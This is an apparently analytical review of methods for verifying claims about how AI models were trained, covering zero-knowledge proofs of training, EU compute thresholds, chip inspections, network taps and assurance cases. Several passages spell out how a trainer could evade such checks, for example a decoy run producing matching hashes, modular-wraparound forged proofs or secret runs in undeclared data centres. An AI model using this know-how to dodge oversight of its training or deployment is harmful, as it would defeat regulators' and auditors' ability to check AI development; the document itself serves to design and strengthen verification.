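They tested six language models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one A100 GPU. Proving a step took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 for the slowest, which has 13 billion weights. Verification took less than four seconds. These times are for single steps, and at about 250 seconds each, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would keep one prover busy for

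10,000 × 250 s = 2,500,000 s ≈ 29 days.

Several GPUs could share this work, because by the end of the run the trainer knows the weights before and after every step and can prove the steps in any order. For example, 29 GPUs could finish in about a day. But each step in the experiments used only one training example. If proving time grew in proportion to batch size, a run with batches of 32 would take a single GPU two and a half years to prove.

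The calculation also leaves out the commitments, which took another 554 seconds for the slowest model. The trainer has to commit to the original weights only once because they don't change, but if all 554 seconds recurred at every step, the run would take 93 days instead of 29.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. This seems too high, because an ordinary step on the smallest model takes 0.89 seconds and its proof takes about 137 times as long, or 312 times with the commitments included. The review also lists a newer system, VFT, which needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and can combine the steps into one certificate for the whole run. The review doesn't give the model size for these figures.

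#### ZKBoost

XGBoost, a popular program for the kind of tabular data that banks and hospitals often use, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a secret set of trees is what XGBoost would have produced from a secret, committed dataset.

The proof checks the finished trees rather than repeating the training. Because the trees already exist, it can start from their leaves and work upwards, verifying that each split is the best available one. The trees can also be checked in parallel. To hide their shape, the trainer fills every gap with dummy branches.

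For 100 trees of depth 5, which have at most 3,100 splits in total, the proof took 19 minutes on a dataset of 569 breast cancer cases, 22 minutes on one of about 30,000 credit card customers, and 53 minutes on one about forest cover. These times were measured on a fast local network. Network speed matters because the two parties exchange between 52 and 154 GB of data, and on a slower network the longest proof took 93 minutes. The verifier has to take part throughout, so the trainer can't publish the proof for others to check later.

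Melissaris and colleagues also found that earlier proofs allowed cheating, because numbers wrap around at p. Suppose a trainer must prove the result of dividing 17 by 5 and rounding down. The proof shows that 17 = 5z + r, with r between 0 and 4, so z should be 3 and r 2. But if p is 101, the trainer can also use z = 23 and r = 3, since 5 · 23 + 3 = 118, which is 17 modulo 101. To prevent this, the proof must also show that z is at most 20, the largest whole number of fives in 101. In XGBoost, a dishonest trainer could use this flaw to pass off a poor split as the best one.

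### Proving a score with zkLLMPoT

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving each training step by proving only an outcome claim. Their system, zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, works in this order:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on them and reports the score with a proof.
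5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is acceptable.

The trainer must commit before seeing the test, because otherwise they could train on it first. This order gives some protection against contaminated benchmarks, but only if the auditor's questions are new. If the auditor picks them from a public benchmark, the model may have been trained on them months before the commitment.

The score can measure how well the model predicts text, how often it refuses harmful requests, or how differently it treats two groups of people. Generating the proof on an A100 took 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. The smaller models' proofs were 17 to 20 MiB.

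These figures cover only the main operations of a language model. The researchers timed the operations separately on artificial numbers, filled some gaps by interpolation, and added up the results according to each model's size. They didn't time a complete proof for a real model answering real questions. The totals also leave out the time spent on commitments. Committing to the weights took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and is needed only once per model, but the trainer also has to commit to the intermediate values in every audit.

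Each proof covers a text of 512 tokens. If the time grew in proportion to the number of texts, a test of 500 such texts would take 6 to 8 hours for the smaller models and 18 hours for the largest.

zkLLMPoT proves nothing about how a model got its weights, although Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training. The proof would still be valid if the trainer had used pirated books, exceeded a legal limit on computation, or copied the weights from a competitor. The researchers acknowledge that a certificate doesn't establish where a model came from. They call zkLLMPoT more efficient than Kaizen because it handles a much larger model in less time, but the two systems prove different claims.

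A customer also needs evidence that the committed model is the one in use. A company could prove the score of its best model and then serve a cheaper one. Proofs for individual answers can provide this evidence, and they are getting faster. According to the review by Xia and colleagues, an earlier system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The vendor Attestable now reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights.

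### ZkAudit combines process and outcome

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) had already combined the two kinds of claim for smaller models. In its system, ZkAudit, the trainer commits to every training example and uses public random numbers to set the order. Training starts from random weights or a public model. The trainer proves each step and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

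An auditor can then ask the trainer to compute any function F(data, weights). The trainer does this in private and returns the result, with a proof that the computation used the same data and weights as the training proof. The function could measure accuracy, search for copyrighted pictures, or check whether a social network's recommendation model suppresses certain posts.

To test the claim that a model was not trained on a test set, F could count how many test questions appear in the training data. A count of zero would be strong evidence because the training proof ties the data to the final weights. However, the count could miss reworded questions, and a public starting model may already have been trained on the test questions.

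ZkAudit was tested on small recommendation models and on image classifiers with a few million weights. The cheapest audits cost about $10 for a recommendation model and $108 for an image classifier. Each proof takes about 10 milliseconds to verify. The trainer has to reveal the model's architecture but not its weights.

The proof starts from the committed data, so, like a hardware attestation, it can't show how the trainer selected that data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also say that ZkAudit doesn't protect against someone planting harmful examples in the data. Melissaris and colleagues go too far when they write that combining a training proof with proofs about the data stops providers from manipulating the data arbitrarily, because such proofs can rule out only what the auditor has thought to check.

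Some versions of ZkAudit also need a root of trust. They rely on public parameters that more than 75 people created together, and those people could forge proofs only if all of them had colluded. Another version needs no such setup.

VeriLoRA and zkLLMPoT don't need this setup either, but both rely on elliptic curves. A future break of these curves would let a trainer forge proofs, much as it would let someone forge signatures. It wouldn't expose the weights in zkLLMPoT, because the random masks hide them even from someone with unlimited computing power. Hash-based proof systems would probably also withstand quantum computers.

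### Proofs and GPUs use different arithmetic

GPUs are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers and rounding the results. Proofs use numbers of 31 to 64 bits in some newer systems and about 256 bits in systems based on elliptic curves. A GPU has to break each 256-bit multiplication into many smaller ones, and until very recently proof software did not use the GPU's specialized matrix units.

Fractions cause a further problem. Modulo 101, half of 7 is 54, because 2 · 54 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. That answer is correct, but it can't serve as an approximation to 3.5. Proof systems therefore store a fraction as a whole number of small units. With units of a thousandth, 0.5 becomes 500. The product of two such numbers is in millionths, so the program has to divide it by 1,000 and round to get back to thousandths, and the trainer has to prove that the program did this correctly.

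Small rounding errors can spoil training. If an update amounts to 0.7 of a unit, rounding down turns it into 0 and the model learns nothing from it. ZkAudit therefore rounds to the nearest unit. To prove that b is a/c rounded in this way, the trainer shows that

2a + c = 2c · b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 7/2, the left side is 16, so b is 4 and r is 0. In the ZkAudit experiments, this rounding raised accuracy by up to 11% compared with rounding down. Smaller units also improve accuracy but make the tables larger. Proving a training step on one image took 47.5 seconds with units of 1/2¹² and 328.3 seconds with units of 1/2¹⁵, so the time nearly doubled with each extra bit.

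A proof that uses whole-number units describes a slightly different computation from an ordinary GPU run. ZkAudit and ZKBoost avoid this mismatch by training with those units from the start. In Melissaris and colleagues' tests, training this way changed XGBoost's accuracy by at most one percentage point. zkLLMPoT uses a rounded copy of the weights, so the proven score applies to that copy. A trainer who has already finished an ordinary run can't use these methods to prove that the run produced exactly the released weights.

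The proof also has to cover every intermediate value, which takes a lot of memory. One VeriLoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes in total. It fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time. When Xia and colleagues tried a model with 13 billion weights, a 40 GB GPU ran out of memory.

Because of these costs, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose results others must be able to check. It favours proofs of random samples for a constant stream of computations, and trusted execution environments where the verifier is willing to trust the hardware.

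### Proofs that tolerate rounding

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) has the trainer prove that its result is close to the exact one, instead of proving every rounding. Both the trainer and the verifier can round as they go.

The verifier always accepts an honest trainer whose result is within Δ₀ of the exact value. With high probability, it rejects any result more than Δ away. Suppose the exact value is 2.5, Δ is 0.01 and Δ₀ is 0.0001. The verifier then accepts an honest claim of 2.50005 and almost certainly rejects a claim of 2.6. A claim of 2.505 lies between the two limits, so neither acceptance nor rejection is guaranteed.

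Allowing small errors makes cheating easier. In the exact check of the matrix product, a false polynomial could match the true one at only a few points, but with rounding it only has to come close. A dishonest prover could therefore shrink its error a little in each round until the verifier accepts it. Bitan and colleagues showed earlier in 2026 how to control this for a single sumcheck, and Das and colleagues extended the method to calculations with many layers. They take all the verifier's random choices from a circle in the complex numbers, where errors stay under control, and calculate the permitted error for each layer by working backwards from the input.

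This result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't report how fast such a proof would run. The method also doesn't yet fit ordinary training. The number of digits shown to be sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so the 16-bit numbers common on GPUs would be too coarse for a deep network. The method covers only calculations made up of additions and multiplications, so a trainer would first have to approximate functions such as the exponential. The trainer would probably also have to prove a long run in short segments, because Jia and colleagues found that rounding differences build up over a whole run.

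## Checking training runs for regulators and between states

Some governments already use facts about a training run to decide which rules apply to a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The company behind it then has extra safety duties and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must itself notify the Commission.

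Trainers also count the operations in their own training runs. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, they have two weeks to report that they have crossed the threshold. They can estimate the number of operations from their GPU records or from the model's architecture, and they must keep a record of the method. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a trainer whose run took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could report 0.9 × 10²⁵ in good faith and stay below the threshold.

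For an ordinary language model, the second method comes down to a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed in training. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

The Commission can request documents and, if they don't suffice, evaluate the model. Article 92 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets it appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code. An implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex also lets it request the weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. This regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

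An official who has the weights can count the parameters, N, but can't determine the amount of training data, D. Source code doesn't show how long a program ran or on which data. The Act doesn't require trainers to commit to a log during training, so the log the Commission receives could have been written after training ended.

### Outside estimates and accusations

Outsiders' estimates of training compute are a poor check on what companies report. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that outsiders generally overestimate the computation used to train its Claude models. According to the company, most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, had guessed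 that one earlier group of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips. Nesov halved the chip estimate after the announcement.

Anthropic's figure may well be right, but the company is reporting on itself, and outsiders have no record to check. McCandlish used the figure to argue that a threshold of 10²⁶ misses some capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's law SB 53. Since June, it has recommended 10²⁵, which would bring more of its own models under regulation, so it is less likely to have understated the figure for its own benefit.

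In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access to data and systems comparable to that of its own risk teams. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all its GPU-hours and their uses. They think such logs alone are too easy to manipulate to verify a slowdown in AI development, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

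*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of training their models on billions of tokens taken from American models. Training a model on another model's output is called distillation, and the agencies accept that it has legitimate uses. They call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data. The figure could be accurate for the final training run and still be a poor guide to the total computation behind the model.

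Some of the agencies' details conflict. They say DeepSeek collected data for its models R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025. Either those entries concern later versions of R1 and V3, or they are wrong.

A training log committed in advance would help settle such a dispute. If the American companies had kept their models' answers, a neutral party could search the committed data for them, though it might miss reworded ones. DeepSeek would also have to show that the log belonged to the real run.

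### Weight snapshots and chip inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the first full scheme for checking large training runs, including those of a rival state. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It starts from the specialized chips that such runs need:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software briefly stops the chip and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server the verifier trusts.
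2. The trainer keeps the weights behind each hash and reports hashes of the training log that led to them.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The trainer opens the log on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. There they repeat parts of the training, confirm that it leads to the snapshot, and check whether the run followed the rules.

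The snapshots have to come at random times because a trainer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. The physical inspections are there because a state with unlimited access to its own chips could probably defeat their attestation, and most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector can find.

Inspectors don't have to see every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a month to perform 10²⁵ operations beyond the permitted limit. At full speed, this takes about 3,800 chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have at least one after 30 days. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.6% chance of holding incriminating evidence, and the chance that s inspections find at least one such chip is

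1 − (1 − 0.036)ˢ

Inspecting 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year, gives a 90% chance of detecting a training run that exceeds the limit. Shavit guarantees this only for runs of at least twice the limit, because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit contain no evidence of a violation.

Shavit assumes there are ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere would then take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

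The scheme requires more of a training log than proof-of-learning does, because a state hiding a forbidden run already has the real log and may willingly spend resources on a convincing false one. Shavit therefore requires the original log, or one very close to it, rather than any log that leads to the same weights. Nobody had a provably secure test for this in 2023. Later that year, Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, introduced a data-order commitment and memory tests that cover part of the problem.

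There are practical difficulties too. The chip has to identify which part of its memory holds weights, and the same chips run climate models and other non-AI work. Shavit expects some chips would have to be exempt until someone finds a reliable way to tell this work from AI work. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the trainer lets the verifier monitor.

### Commitments to a run that never took place

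*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a scheme that needs no new chips and doesn't reveal the log. The trainer commits to its data, initial weights and procedure before training, publishes hashes of intermediate results during the run, and answers random challenges with zero-knowledge proofs.

On their own, such commitments can describe a run that never took place on the cluster being checked. Suppose a company has agreed to train only a small model on filtered data. It publishes commitments to both, then uses its 16,000 GPUs to train a much larger model on unfiltered data, while a few machines elsewhere carry out the small run and produce its hashes. The hashes match, and the company can answer every challenge truthfully because it did compute the small run. The verifier can't tell from the commitments what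 the 16,000 GPUs were doing.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore add a record that the trainer doesn't control. In a large run, the machines exchange gradients and weights over a network at every step. The verifier installs listen-only taps on the cables, and each tap hashes what passes through. If the software always does its arithmetic in the same order, the weights, the batch and the procedure fully determine these messages. When challenged, the trainer has to prove that the declared step produces the message whose hash the tap recorded. In the example, the taps would have recorded traffic from the large model, which the small run can't reproduce.

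The taps' records can also be used to count exchanges. Each training step involves a fixed number of them, so if a trainer runs 120,000 steps but declares 100,000, the record will contain 20% more exchanges than the declared steps would produce.

Until such taps exist at the required speed, network cards that attest to their own software could be used instead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard these as a temporary solution, because the verifier has to trust the card's manufacturer. For a regime meant to hold against well-resourced states, they want the verifier's own taps everywhere.

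### Answering a random challenge

The checks begin before the main run. Once the trainer has published its commitments, the verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the declared procedure, which links the commitments to a working program.

During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and add the hashes to a hash chain. The verifier signs the latest hash to fix that stretch of the chain, and only then reveals which steps and values it wants to check. The trainer repeats the computation and feeds the results, which stay secret, into a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The machine produces a proof that the results match the published hashes and the taps' record, and that the sampled outputs follow from their inputs. The proof covers the GPU's rounded arithmetic, so the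 trainer doesn't have to use whole-number arithmetic.

The proof samples 4,605 values from each large intermediate result it checks. If 1% of the values are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

If a random check has a 1% chance of missing every error when one value in 1,000 is wrong, it has about a 95% chance of doing so when one in 100,000 is wrong. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how small a deviation could be and still be worth making.

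The verifier also samples the steps. For a run of 100,000 steps, the suggested sample is 10,000 challenges that each check a single operation, 600 larger ones and ten that each check a whole step. A given step therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked in full. A trainer who adds 500 test questions to one batch would probably not be caught, which is also true of Training Witnesses.

The scheme is much stronger on the total amount of computation. The trainer commits to a maximum in advance, and each proof carries a running total that must stay below it. Exceeding the limit by much requires a larger model, more data or more steps than declared, and each leaves traces throughout the run. For example, if a trainer secretly uses α times as much data as it committed to, a random check of one step's input misses this with probability 1/α. The chance that Q checks catch it is

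1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks are enough to detect a doubling of the data with 99% probability, and 49 to detect a 10% increase. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only compliance with a computation limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

### What it might cost

Nobody has built the whole system. The estimates below are for a model the size of Llama 3.1, with a training budget of $100 million.

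| Item | Estimated cost, as a share of training | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Making each step exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | Tests on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% | A target for improved software; an early version added 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Less than 0.1% | 810 GB per step, or 81 TB |
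| Answering challenges | About 0.33% | An assumed proving speed |
| Total | About 2% to 10% | |

Only the largest item is based on measurements of training. Its overhead rose with text length, from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192 tokens, the longest tested. Developers often train on longer texts.

The 81 terabytes hold the weights from only 100 steps, which last less than an hour and a half if a run of 100,000 steps takes two months. To answer challenges about older steps, the trainer must keep the weights from every step, which would take 81 petabytes, or recompute them from checkpoints. Both figures leave out the optimizer state, which is needed to check an update and can take up several times as much space as the weights.

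Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. The estimate assumes coordinated progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest problem is proving the gradient calculations of a language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody had done even for a model with a million weights. If that is impossible, the scheme would need a redesign.

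### Baker's objections and the reply

Mauricio Baker and colleagues are more sceptical about zero-knowledge proofs in *Verifying international agreements on AI* (2025). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker's team puts the overhead for training at a factor of about 500,000 and warns that the trainer would have to reveal the model's architecture. Shavit had also ruled out such proofs in 2023 as too inefficient for models with billions of weights and long training runs.

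Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that these assessments are accurate for earlier proof systems but not for zero-knowledge verification in general. Their virtual machine checks samples of results that the GPUs have already computed instead of repeating the training, which they say makes the overhead about five orders of magnitude smaller. The trainer keeps the architecture secret by publishing only its hash, although an outsider could still infer the number of layers and the approximate size of the model.

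The answer on secrecy is convincing, but the cost comparison isn't like for like. The factor of 500,000 presumably describes a proof of the whole computation, whereas the 2% to 10% covers making a run checkable and proving a small part of it. By the paper's own figures, a proof of one full step costs about $14,000, even with sampling, so proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. The scheme is affordable because the verifier leaves most steps unproved, and whether that is acceptable depends on the claim being checked.

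Baker's figure may also be too high for current methods. The factor was a few hundred at most for VeriLoRA's smallest model, although LoRA fine-tuning is much simpler than full training.

### Traffic and models that the scheme doesn't cover

The taps capture only traffic between machines. The GPUs inside a machine, usually eight, exchange data over their own connections, and large runs often split each layer among them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the GPUs could attest to this traffic, but current chips can't do this at the required speed. Even the best existing setting for making these exchanges exactly repeatable cuts the bandwidth for large messages by 64%.

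Even between machines, the hashes are useful only if the verifier knows which bytes on the cable belong to which gradient. The communication software on NVIDIA's GPUs has no fixed public format for this, so someone would have to modify it or persuade NVIDIA to provide one.

The scheme covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them per token. The network computes these choices during training, so the trainer would have to commit to them at every step and prove them too.

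The scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the trainer can't commit to examples that the model hasn't generated yet. The trainer could instead commit to the random seeds and prove that the model produced the examples. If a second model scores them, that model needs its own training record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the examples.

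An honest trainer could also fail a challenge, because GPUs occasionally make undetected errors, perhaps once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use. A run of ten million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 of them, and a single error looks the same as a deliberate change. Punishing every mismatch would therefore lead a verifier to accuse honest trainers, but forgiving rare mismatches would let dishonest trainers pass off a few deliberate changes as GPU errors.

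### Undeclared data centres

Taps and challenges work only where the verifier knows there is something to check. A state could let inspectors into one data centre and keep a complete and accurate log there while training a forbidden model in another.

Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. An international body could monitor their production, track each chip to its buyer and record the owner in a register. Random inspections would confirm that the owner still has the chip. If chips went missing on the way, the last known holder would be responsible.

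A register of chips would miss the hundreds of thousands sold before it began, many of which lack the necessary security features. Several owners could also each lend a small share of their chips to one secret run, and inspectors would find it harder to detect that run if they checked each owner separately. According to Shavit, these gaps mean that runs below a certain size can escape detection.

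McCandlish's statement suggests that this minimum matters more than people had assumed. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 3,200 H100s running at full speed for a year, and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 320. backslashN calls the news bad for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computation. One of these, Plan A, would make progress in algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit it. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause in development therefore couldn't last as long.

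Nesov is less pessimistic, because the most dangerous abilities may still require more than 10²⁶ operations. But as algorithms improve, inspectors have to look for smaller runs. With ten million H100s in the world, Shavit's method takes about 6,000 inspections a year to catch runs of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 77,000 to catch runs of 10²⁵ operations.

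## Joining the records into one argument, and testing it against false reports

A verifier may have a signed log, a few replayed steps and a hardware attestation, and still not know whether the trainer's claim is true. Each record covers only part of the model's history, so the verifier must also work out whether the records together support the claim.

A record can exist without providing sufficient evidence. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measured how often checks miss this, using 64 synthetic cases about decisions by AI agents. A check that only looked for a trace judged insufficient evidence to be sufficient in 75% of the cases. A scorer that examined each property separately, such as who acted and under what authority, never made this mistake, though its average accuracy was only 56%.

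*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a stricter way to build an assurance case, developed mainly for systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants. At each step, the subclaims must guarantee the claim above them if they are all true. If they only make it likely, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing. Assurance 2.0 also separates a measured claim, such as "the two hashes match", from the useful claim that the verifier wants to draw from it, such as "nobody has changed the log". The step between them needs its own justification.

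Safety cases for AI systems are hard to keep up to date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may update a model without notice, so the system in use may no longer be the one that someone assessed. This is less of a problem for a claim about a model's history, because a hash identifies the exact file the claim covers. An updated model has a different hash and needs a new case.

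### One model, five subclaims

Suppose a company claims that it built model M from dataset D with recipe R and never used test set T. The verifier first has to replace the vague terms with precise ones, a step that Assurance 2.0 calls concretion. M, D and R can each be identified by a hash, and T can be a list of 500 questions. "Used" is harder to define, because the company can use a test set without training on it.

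For example, a company could train 20 models that would each answer 80% of such questions correctly on average, then release the one with the highest score on T. With 500 questions, scores vary by about 1.8 percentage points through luck alone. If luck affects each model's score independently, the best of the 20 will score about three points too high. No batch in any run contains a question from T, but the company has used T to choose the model, so the claim has to rule out this kind of selection too.

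The main claim then breaks into five subclaims.

| Subclaim | Best evidence | What still rests on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| The released weights end the record | The hash of the released file matches the last commitment in the log | If the weights are secret, that the company really serves this model |
| Each update follows R on D | Exact replay; if the data is secret, a zero-knowledge proof for a small model or attestation for a larger one | Any human ratings or other outside judgements used in training |
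| No update is missing | Replay across the links between recorded steps | That there were no earlier runs and no training on unrecorded machines |
| D contains nothing from T | A search of all the data by an approved program, with an attestation or proof of the result | Whether a similar passage counts as a reworded question |
| D is what its description says | The source's operator signs the original collection, and hardware attests to the cleaning | Where the data came from, who consented to its use, and whether the collection was complete |

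Anyone can check the weights in seconds if the company publishes them. If it only answers queries over the internet, customers have to take its word unless it provides proofs or attestations for individual answers.

Exact replay is the best evidence for the updates when an auditor is allowed to see the data, because it doesn't depend on anyone's signing key. However, it made training Open-1B several times slower. Replay that tolerates small errors is weaker evidence, especially if the trainer didn't commit to the data order in advance.

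The five subclaims alone don't guarantee the main claim. A trainer could put the test questions into the training program instead of the dataset, or start from weights already trained on them. Assurance 2.0 handles such conditions with a side-claim, in this case that neither the code of R nor the starting weights contain anything from T. The trainer can use a public random number to show this for the starting weights, but someone has to read the code to check it.

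The pieces of evidence also have to concern the same objects. In the framework by Balan and colleagues, each stage's inputs must be the previous stage's outputs. In 2025, they noted that existing pipelines couldn't fully verify the stage that turns raw data into a training set. Even where evidence exists, different systems fingerprint the same dataset differently. A training log may contain a Merkle root, PAL*M multiplies hashes together, and a zero-knowledge proof may use another commitment. A verifier who receives all three can't tell whether they describe the same dataset. An attested program could link them by reading the data once, computing all the fingerprints and signing them together.

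### Why exact hashes miss reworded questions

Suppose T contains the question "A train covers 60 km in 45 minutes. What is its speed?" and a document in D contains the question "How fast is a train that needs three quarters of an hour for 60 km?" The questions have the same answer, 80 km/h, but share no three consecutive words.

A search for exact hashes can't find the match. A good hash function gives unrelated results for similar texts, so changing a single letter changes about half the bits of a SHA-256 hash. This makes even a tiny alteration to a log visible, but it also means the hashes of a question and its rewording are no more alike than those of two unrelated texts. Searching for shorter passages doesn't solve the problem, because a search for two-word passages would find "60 km" in the document about the train but also in many road guides.

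The verifier could instead approve a program that compares meanings, and have it run on the secret data inside protected hardware or under a zero-knowledge proof. Such a program raises some false alarms and misses some rewordings. Comparing 500 questions with a billion passages makes 500 billion pairs, so even one false alarm per billion pairs would leave 500 passages for someone to read. Estimating how many rewordings the program missed would be even harder, because researchers can test it only on rewordings they already know about.

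The measured claim is therefore that a named program with certain settings found no match, which is weaker than the useful claim that D contains nothing from T. As with zkLLMPoT, the auditor can narrow this gap by choosing new test questions after the trainer's commitment, but D may still contain the documents the auditor based them on.

### When the check needs an outside answer

A program can't work out from the data alone whether a publisher licensed a book or whether a reader would regard two questions as the same, so it needs answers from people. This is a problem for a trainer who wants to keep D secret, because the queries sent to them may reveal what D contains.

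Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız studied this problem in general in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2 October 2026). They call the outside source, which could be a doctor, a laboratory, a database or the web, an oracle. They prove that some computations that depend on an oracle can't be verified in zero knowledge, even if the verifier does as much work as the original computation.

Their proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones. Each row has a secret label of m bits, and the table has 2ᵐ rows and m columns. A small version with m = 2 could look like this:

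| Label | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros, here the one labelled 01, and wants to keep the label secret. The oracle reveals an entry only to someone who names its row. With four rows, anyone can search the whole table, but with m = 100 the table is too large to search.

Suppose the table has no all-zero row, which is true of about 37% of large random tables. A cheating prover picks a row at random, pretends that it contains only zeros, and otherwise follows the honest procedure. A verifier that never looks at that row sees what it would see if the claim were true, so it must reach the same verdict in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, it has to look up the row, which requires the secret label. A protocol that reliably exposes cheating therefore reveals the secret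 to the verifier when the prover is honest. This remains true even if the protocol adds an opponent who argues against the prover.

The obstacle disappears if the oracle signs each answer together with the question. Suppose a trainer wants to show that a publishers' register lists every book in D as licensed:

1. The trainer asks the register about each book and receives a signed answer.
2. It commits to D and keeps the questions, answers and signatures secret.
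3. It proves in zero knowledge that it has a valid signed "yes" for every book in the committed dataset.
4. The verifier checks the proof with the register's public key, without contacting the register.

Chiesa and colleagues show that this approach works for every computation that relies on an oracle, provided that secure hash functions exist. Verifying also takes much less work than the original computation. The result is theoretical, but it covers cases that ordinary proofs of training leave out, such as training that depends on ratings by people.

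The signer has to be honest, though. If an employee of the register marks a pirated book as licensed, the signature and the proof are still valid. The trainer has proved only that the register marked the book as licensed, and cryptography can't prove that the author agreed. The register also receives every query, so it learns which books are in D even though the verifier doesn't. The method is therefore most useful when the signer is independent of the trainer and can be trusted to keep the contents of D secret.

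### Recording doubts as defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three kinds, which are easy to illustrate with model M:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false. For example, a former employee may have a copy of a batch that contains question 17 from T.
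- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example because the key that signed the log was on a stolen laptop.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning. Matching hashes, for example, don't show that the computer processed the batches in the log.

In Assurance 2.0, someone has to investigate each defeater and give it its own argument. If the defeater is right, the developer must change the case, and perhaps the system too. If it is wrong, it stays in the file with the reasons, so that later reviewers don't have to repeat the investigation. The developer can also accept a small problem as a residual doubt, though ten minor doubts of the same kind may be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

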